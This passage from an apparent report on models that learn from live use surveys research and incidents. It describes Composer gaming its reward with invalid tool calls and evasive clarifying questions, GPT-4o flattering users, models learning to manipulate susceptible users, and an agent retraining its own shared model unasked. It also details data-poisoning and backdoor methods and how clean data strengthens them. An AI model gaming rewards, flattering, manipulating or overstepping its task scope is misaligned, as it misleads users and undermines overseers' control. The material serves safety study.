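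The conditions that favour subliminal learning are common in updates. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect was usually absent when all the weights could change freely, but often strong when training used small adapters or penalised changes to the model. Developers use both methods to prevent forgetting. Adding more data also strengthened the effect.

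Models can pass on traits through ordinary prose as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's accurate paraphrases picked up the teacher's preference for dolphins. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A filter based on meaning would pass both kinds of text.

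A deliberate attack can also work between models without a common origin. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that worked whichever model produced the data and whichever model trained on it. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Some defences may do better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer of preferences for particular animals without harming performance. Most of this research uses harmless preferences, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

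### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A developer who can't judge data by reading it could train a trial model on a suspicious batch and check how the model behaves. Clarke and colleagues found that this can also fail, because some poisoned data has almost no effect until it is combined with clean data.

In the main experiment, a teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same teacher model without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and none from other users. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

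The two-weight model helps explain this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so training can link the German trait to either. Linking it to the task, through u, requires a smaller change to the model, so training favours that link. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the trait stays hidden. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so training on them lowers u and leaves only the name to account for the trait.

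Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The resistance is greater for the trigger, so c is much larger than a.

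With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, however many there are, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. Researchers trained a small image classifier to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when the image had a white patch in one corner. At first, the patch made it misread only 9.8% of the other digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the share rose to 60.5%.

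Another test involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such a prompt so that the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. The student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt but only 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are each run's highest rates, so they may overstate the final effect.

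Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, and in the running average it weakened the attack. These results are compatible because clean data can contradict the poison, have no bearing on it, or help the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples. In the German experiment, general instructions used in place of the clean number lists did not strengthen the attack, and the attack needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

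Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and purpose-built data, so the size of the risk in a commercial product is unknown. But in a product that learns from its users, the attacker would not need to supply the contrast, because thousands of honest people make similar requests. A trial update on one contributor's data could therefore look safe when the full update is not. Running the trial on the mixed data would be more realistic, but testers would still have to include the trigger in their questions to see the effect. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, removing features that reveal where examples came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing the data. Removing these features would not help if the trigger were part of the request itself, such as the name of a programming library.

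## Harmful drift without an attacker

A model that learns from its users can become less safe even if every user is honest. A single update may make it less safe, or the harm may build up through drift, an unintended, gradual change in behaviour over successive updates.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training on unrelated material can partly undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent them several hundred harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

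Newer studies differ on how large the effect is. At the high end, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that fulfilled almost no harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model fulfilled 85.7% of harmful requests. A model that had learned to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar training, so a test of general ability could easily miss the problem.

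Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples cause the damage, in which case a developer could filter them out. They compared training examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted little, and examples chosen at random. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree, so removing the outliers would not have helped.

They then looked inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can decode the output of any layer into scores for possible next words. For each layer, Guo and colleagues calculated

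m = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

The model tends to refuse if m is positive at the last layer. In the original model, m became positive near the end. The harmless training left the refusal signal in place but strengthened a competing compliance signal. The refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so m stayed negative.

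This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. Training only a LoRA adapter also reduced the early loss of refusals, but this protection weakened as the training data grew. An adapter that keeps learning from a customer for months could therefore lose that protection.

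### Why some harmless data is worse

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data barely affected three small models. They then built a harmless dataset that had a larger effect. They took ordinary questions and answers, reworded each question to make the model more likely to refuse it, and kept the original answer. A content filter flagged none of the resulting examples.

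The table gives the average harmfulness of each model's answers to a set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless examples reworded to provoke refusals | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
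| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The reworded examples taught the model to answer questions it would have refused before, and as a result it also answered requests it should still have refused. The damage increased with the share of training questions that the model initially refused. Across four versions of the dataset with identical answers, that share rose from 6% to 88%, and the harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

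Training on harmless questions that the model initially refused was not always enough to make it accept harmful requests. In another test, Wang and colleagues added four alarming words to each harmless question. When the words came at the end, the model refused 94% of the questions before training, and after training it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. When the same words were scattered through the question, it refused 91% before training, but afterwards it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. The model can learn to ignore alarming words that always appear in the same place, but if they could be anywhere, training has to weaken refusals more broadly. The researchers ran each condition only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

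The two studies used different models and tests, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA adapters, which Guo and colleagues found protective when there was little data. Harmless training could therefore weaken a model's refusals, but it is hard to predict by how much for a particular product.

Honest users may unintentionally produce the more dangerous kind of data. A programmer who asks how to kill a process, gets a refusal and presses thumbs-down is complaining about a genuine mistake. Training on many such complaints teaches the model to answer harmless requests it would previously have refused, much as the reworded examples did. Real complaints also vary in wording, so the model can't learn to ignore words in one fixed place.

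How much this matters probably depends on the share of such data in an update. Using training sets of 1,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that the model failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests when a tenth of the examples were reworded and 94% when all of them were. Most of the increase came after the reworded share passed 70%. Even when all the examples were reworded, the harmfulness score was only 2.47, so many of the answers would not have been very useful to a criminal. A shared chatbot is unlikely to reach such high shares, but a private adapter for a security firm could come much closer, because the firm's staff ask alarming but legitimate questions all day.

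### Models that train themselves

Some systems generate their own training tasks, so people have even less opportunity to add safety examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affected models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. A computer runs the code to check each solution, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for inventing problems it can learn from.

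| Starting model | Safe answers to harmful requests, before | After | Refusals to write malicious code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

The falls in the first pair of columns are modest. The drop from 64.0% to 59.5% means 18 more unsafe answers to 400 test requests, which could be chance in a single model. But all four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests, one with more than 21,000 requests. The researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so the falls did not come from one bad step.

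The near-disappearance of refusals to write malicious code is more striking. Absolute Zero rewards working code and gives no reward for declining to write it. But these models were not very safe to begin with, since the coding models already failed to refuse about two-thirds of the malicious requests. A chatbot with much stronger safety training might keep more of its refusals, or its refusal rate might fall further because it starts higher.

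Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and chooses practice tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, the share of risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On tasks involving fraudulent websites, the unsafe share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent also carried out a request to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. It became safer in one category, CAPTCHA tasks, where the unsafe share fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

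A short round of safety training raised the smaller general model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 72% of what self-training had removed. Repeating this after every update would require more training, and a system that recovered only 72% each time would still become less safe with each update.

In the same study, notes accumulated from earlier work caused a larger fall in a coding agent's refusal rate, from 99.4% to 54.4%. The agent's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original agent.

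### How Composer gamed its reward

Training can also go wrong when the reward differs slightly from what users want. The best-documented cases come from Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which learns from live use.

Before releasing a new Composer checkpoint, Cursor runs tests, including the CursorBench benchmark, to look for significant declines. Jackson and colleagues also compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The improved version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but a company that updates its model several times a day can accumulate many of them.

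The same process produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls, which kept those failures out of the training data.

Training can encourage a behavior it never rewarded. Suppose that, on a hard task, a model makes an honest attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Most of the honest attempts fail and get a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. The broken calls are discarded and get no reward, but they become more likely because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

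In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes appropriate, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

A simplified reward shows where the incentive comes from. Let a kept edit earn 1, an undone edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a chance p of being kept then earns an average of

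p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p is 0.4, editing earns −0.2, so asking a question scores better.

Cursor's other learning product, Tab, likewise earns 0 when it shows no suggestion, but there the result was useful. Tab made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users saw far fewer unwanted suggestions and lost almost no useful ones. Staying silent suits Tab because its suggestions interrupt people while they type, but it doesn't suit Composer, whose users have asked it to change a program.

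### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, because it can exploit every part of the product that collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so each hack helps developers find the flaw it exploited.

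The company itself says that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, and the argument depends on that condition. Reward hacking happens when the condition fails. In the clarifying-questions case, real users were involved throughout, and the reward still favoured the wrong behaviour. Cursor noticed because somebody was monitoring how the model behaved as well as how much reward it earned.

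The usual measures of success can improve while a product gets worse. Suppose a coding agent receives 100 requests, half of them easy and half hard, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. If it attempts everything, users keep 70 of the 100 edits. If it avoids the hard requests by asking questions, users keep 45 of 50. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users get 25 fewer useful edits.

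Frequent updates also make slow changes hard to see. If each update reduced the rate of editing by 1%, a test that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would probably not distinguish the change from noise. After 144 updates, which is 30 days at one update every five hours, the rate would be 0.99^144, or about 24%, of its original level.

Live use has an advantage over simulation, which can't reproduce everything that annoys a programmer. It should expose cheating fastest when the user notices the problem at once and has a reason to object, as when a program doesn't run. It is much less likely to expose a security flaw that the user never sees. In either case, the cheating reaches customers before anyone catches it, whereas a simulated failure affects nobody. If users like the behaviour that harms them, their reactions won't expose it.

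### When users reward what harms them

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025), describe a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

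OpenAI had trained the model on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's stored memories of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general.

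A small example shows how adding a signal can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on both the main signal and user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 on ratings. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer earns 0.6 and the flattering one earns

0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.4 + 0.5w

Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. If a developer raised w from 0.1 to 0.3, training would still favour the honest answer, but a further increase to 0.5 would make it favour the flattering one. A developer who had seen no harm from the first increase might reasonably expect none from the second.

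People approved this update, so it was not autonomous. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small comparison trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm their doubts. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Human approval therefore gives limited protection when the approvers rely on the same kind of evidence as the training. Users' ratings helped create the problem, and users' reactions then helped the model pass its trial. But an automatic process using only the test scores and trial results would have released the same model, with no expert testers to raise doubts. The model could also have drifted further before anyone noticed, since the three days before OpenAI began withdrawing it would allow about 14 updates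 at Cursor's rate.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, that training on user feedback could produce worse behaviour than flattery. They trained models on the reactions of simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking services, and some of these users rated harmful answers highly. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users, even when such users made up only 2% of the total, while behaving normally with everyone else. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

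Problems that affect a small group are easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none from those users. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the susceptible users are satisfied.

Williams and colleagues also tried letting other raters veto the users' feedback. This reduced or removed the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others it made the behaviour subtler and harder to detect. Vetoes filter out only the manipulation that the raters recognise, so the model can still be rewarded for manipulation they miss and can learn to avoid the vetoes.

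Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but later studies of real people point in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

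Ratings in a commercial product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might be distorting a person's beliefs or taking over their decisions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Neither study trained a model on the feedback it collected, so they don't show how much such training would change a model. But they suggest that training a product to maximise ratings would push it towards answers that are bad for some users.

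Private adapters could make this worse. In a shared model, most people's feedback doesn't reward manipulation, so the model would have to identify susceptible users to learn to manipulate them. An adapter trained only on one susceptible person's ratings could become manipulative without learning to tell users apart.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of these cases, someone had decided that the model would keep learning. An experiment by the AI security company Irregular shows that an agent can also start an update nobody requested. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) studied a system in which separate copies of one open model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies ran on the organisation's own computers and loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

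The application translated plain English into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular invented for the experiment. For example, when asked to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table, it was supposed to produce the kelp command that adds a column with the new values. At the start, it got none of the test queries right.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, changing the weights or releasing a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, the weights, the training software and the means to deploy a new model.

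The agent traced the wrong results to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new checkpoint. This changed the application, as the task required, but also the model that would power the agent in future. Any other service that used the same checkpoint would have received the new weights too.

Agents proposed fine-tuning much more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and much less often when there was a clear way to fix the application's own software. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update, which requires preparing data, training the model and deploying the result, so agents proposed more updates than they finished.

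Better models may close that gap. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights improved itself by editing its weights, while smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers had given that model the task of editing itself, so the result doesn't show whether a model would do so unprompted.

Irregular also demonstrated two harmful side effects of letting an agent choose the training data. The retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. In an ordinary repair, the information would have stayed in a file that the organisation could protect or delete. Retraining could also remove a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to the original fault.

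Each step could look like normal engineering, since companies routinely fine-tune models to improve them and replace checkpoints to deploy the improvements. A company might give an agent permission to do both without deciding that a request to fix one application should allow it to change the model that all the other applications use.

The setup was highly artificial and made retraining unusually attractive. No model could have learned kelp beforehand, because the language existed only in the experiment. The application therefore failed every time, and the model was part of the problem. The researchers also gave the agent everything it needed to replace the model. The experiment shows that an agent can do this when conditions favour it, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in real organisations. A company that uses a model through another firm's service normally has no access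 to the model's weights, so its agents can't replace them. The risk is greatest for companies that host an open model themselves and give a coding agent the same permissions as their engineers.

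## Offensive and extremist output and the damage to reputation

Insecure code or a weakened refusal can go unnoticed for months, but anyone can recognise racist or extremist output, and a single screenshot of it can spread worldwide. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its users, although outsiders still don't know whether its weights ever changed.

### Microsoft's Tay

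Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old woman. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to see how such a chatbot would fare in a different culture. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the developers built filters, ran user studies and stress-tested Tay before launch. They expected it to improve by talking to more people. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its speech to each user.

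Within hours, some users were sending Tay racist and sexist messages, and Tay was posting similar ones to other people. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". Microsoft deleted some of the tweets, then suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

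The filters had worked on some subjects. For example, Tay gave safe, prewritten answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. But a list of sensitive subjects protects a chatbot only on the subjects its developers thought to include.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised. He attributed the tweets to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, and said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, Microsoft put it back online by accident during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and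 released a successor, Zo, that December.

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Tay posted many of its worst tweets after users typed "repeat after me" followed by something offensive. Repeating a sentence on command doesn't require any learning, but Microsoft never explained whether its developers had built in this ability or Tay had learned it.

Other tweets, including the one about the Holocaust, were not repetitions of this kind. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged posts of its own. Even those posts don't prove that its weights had changed, because at least four mechanisms could have produced them:

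- Tay may have responded to the tone of the current conversation, as any chatbot can.
- It may have stored users' messages and reused them as replies to other people.
- The public data that Microsoft trained it on before launch may have contained similar remarks.
- Microsoft's software may have trained it on users' tweets during the day, changing its weights.

If someone had asked Tay the same questions from a new account before and after the abuse, a consistent change in the answers would have shown that something lasting had changed, though possibly a database rather than the weights. Microsoft has never published such a test, identified the vulnerability or described how Tay learned, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the output, if any, came from weight changes. The incident is strong evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours of its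 release, but it reveals little about weight poisoning.

### Three other chatbots

Three later cases look similar from the outside but had different causes.

| Chatbot | Cause of the offensive output | Had it learned from its own users? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Microsoft never published it | Unknown |
| Lee Luda (2021) | Replies copied from private messages | No, the messages came from other apps |
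| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | The model as released, often after hostile prompting | Not yet |
| Grok (2025) | Old instructions restored by mistake, according to xAI | No, according to xAI |

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, but in January 2021 people complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes how the chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab, had trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of two other apps. It chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages sent by women in their twenties, rather than composing them.

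An offensive reply could therefore repeat a stranger's private remark word for word, and Scatter Lab could have stopped the chatbot from using that remark again by deleting it from the database. The case shows that a chatbot can pass on prejudice from private conversations, which matters for any product that trains on chats, but it doesn't show a model getting worse through use.

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August 2022. By Monday it was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election, according to Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*. The offensive replies came from the model as released, together with what users typed and what it found when it searched the internet. The incident looked like a repeat of Tay because Meta had advertised a chatbot that improved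 through conversation, but Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a slower process, in which Meta would collect conversations, train on them and then release a new version. When the complaints began, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and was still planning to use them.

Meta's later research gives some idea of what unfiltered training on those conversations would have done. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 of them in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Roughly 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to trick the chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 10.3% of people's messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's. Hostile conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages but about 62% of its inappropriate ones, estimated from the rates the reviewers found.

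The researchers then trained a smaller version of the model in several ways. Adding all the users' messages to the training data cut the share of replies that an automatic judge rated as good from about 83% to 79%. Training on the chatbot's own replies, which a classifier had sorted into good and bad, raised that share to 90.4%. But in the most hostile conversations, this version gave safe replies 59.8% of the time, down from 64.2%, until the researchers added training examples aimed at safety. A model's average performance can therefore improve even as it gets worse with the users most likely to publicise its mistakes.

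Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

The update had accidentally restored old instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it. The instructions were live for 16 hours.

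According to xAI, Grok learned nothing from its users' posts, which affected its output only because it was reading them at the time. But the instructions may not explain everything. Some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. In a post quoted by Maginative, Musk also wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The instructions and the underlying model could both have contributed, since an instruction to be blunt may produce hate speech in one model and only rudeness in another. xAI discloses little about Grok's training data, as The Decoder notes, so outsiders can't tell how much the weights contributed.

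### How narrow training can produce broad extremism

A model could become hateful even if its developer removed every hateful message from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. This effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, is called emergent misalignment.

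In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect at OpenAI with other kinds of data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 questions from outside the training data. Every set of wrong answers led to malicious output, and none of the correct sets did. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

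The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

Rewards can have the same effect as training examples. When researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in one field, it also became malicious in others. This is closer to learning from user ratings, because a reward, like a rating, is just a number, with no malicious text for a filter to find.

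To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about firing at houses. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. They concluded that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it.

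A simplified calculation shows how a few bad answers in the training data could change a model's behavior broadly. Suppose a model acts as a careful assistant 99% of the time and as a malicious character 1% of the time. The assistant gives bad advice in 5% of its answers, and the character in 90%. If training treats each answer as evidence of which one gave it, a bad answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A good answer multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Two bad answers would raise the malicious character's share from 1% to 77%. That character also has opinions about money, politics and people, so the change would extend beyond the subject of the training data.

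By the same calculation, with these invented numbers, the malicious character becomes more likely only if more than about 44% of the answers are bad. In the real experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which the test questions revealed no problem.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the model infers the intent behind the data, and others point to the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the pattern depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

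### Large differences between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured abusive content and discrimination separately. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model was abusive in 10% of answers before training, a score of 0.31 would mean it was abusive in about 38% afterwards. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

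| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion weights | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For most of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on correct answers to the same questions, which had almost no effect. Ministral's scores may be somewhat too high, because the model also lost general ability. The two newest models were the least affected, but Qwen's result may be due to its unusual design, which gives adapters less influence over the model.

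After training on insecure code, the eight models gave an average of zero misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard. The same models scored 0.18 for discrimination on the new benchmark. A company that tested only with the standard questions could have released a more discriminatory model without knowing it.

### Whether ordinary user data could have this effect

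The datasets in these experiments were artificial, and in most of them every answer was bad. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on human-written material, including insecure code from public projects, wrong solutions to math problems, and questions and answers that were faulty or broke OpenAI's content rules. Misalignment stayed below 1% in every model that still wrote coherently.

Less coherent models scored higher for misalignment, including those trained on harmless human writing. One model trained on ordinary Python code suggested that a user could keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. The toxic persona feature was largely inactive in these models, so the researchers believe this was a different problem from emergent misalignment. They did not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

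These results are fairly reassuring for a shared model. Even among BlenderBot's users, about 10% of messages were inappropriate, well below the 25% share of bad health advice that caused mild misalignment. The comparison is rough because insults and bad advice are different kinds of data. A private adapter is more exposed because it has few contributors.

Well-meaning users could also contribute by giving a thumbs-up to health advice that is pleasant but wrong. The training data would then start to resemble the subtly wrong advice in the OpenAI experiments, which caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The kind of reward hacking that Cursor found in Composer seems less likely to produce extremism. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for broad misalignment, although they became more deceptive.

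### Why the public blames the company

Hostile users provoked much of the output in these cases, but it appeared under the company's name. Someone who sees a screenshot can identify the company but usually knows nothing about the user. The company also chose to release the chatbot and decided what it could learn from.

Microsoft changed its position within a day. On the Thursday, a spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In his apology on the Friday, Lee still called the abuse an attack but accepted full responsibility.

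Some commentators blamed the users. Santa Clara University describes a debate about whether Tay's creators or the society it learned from was at fault, with XiaoIce as the comparison. XiaoIce's better record in China suggests that users make a difference. But the company decides where to launch a chatbot and who can use it, and hostile users became easier to foresee after Tay. Meyer was still comparing BlenderBot with Tay in 2022.

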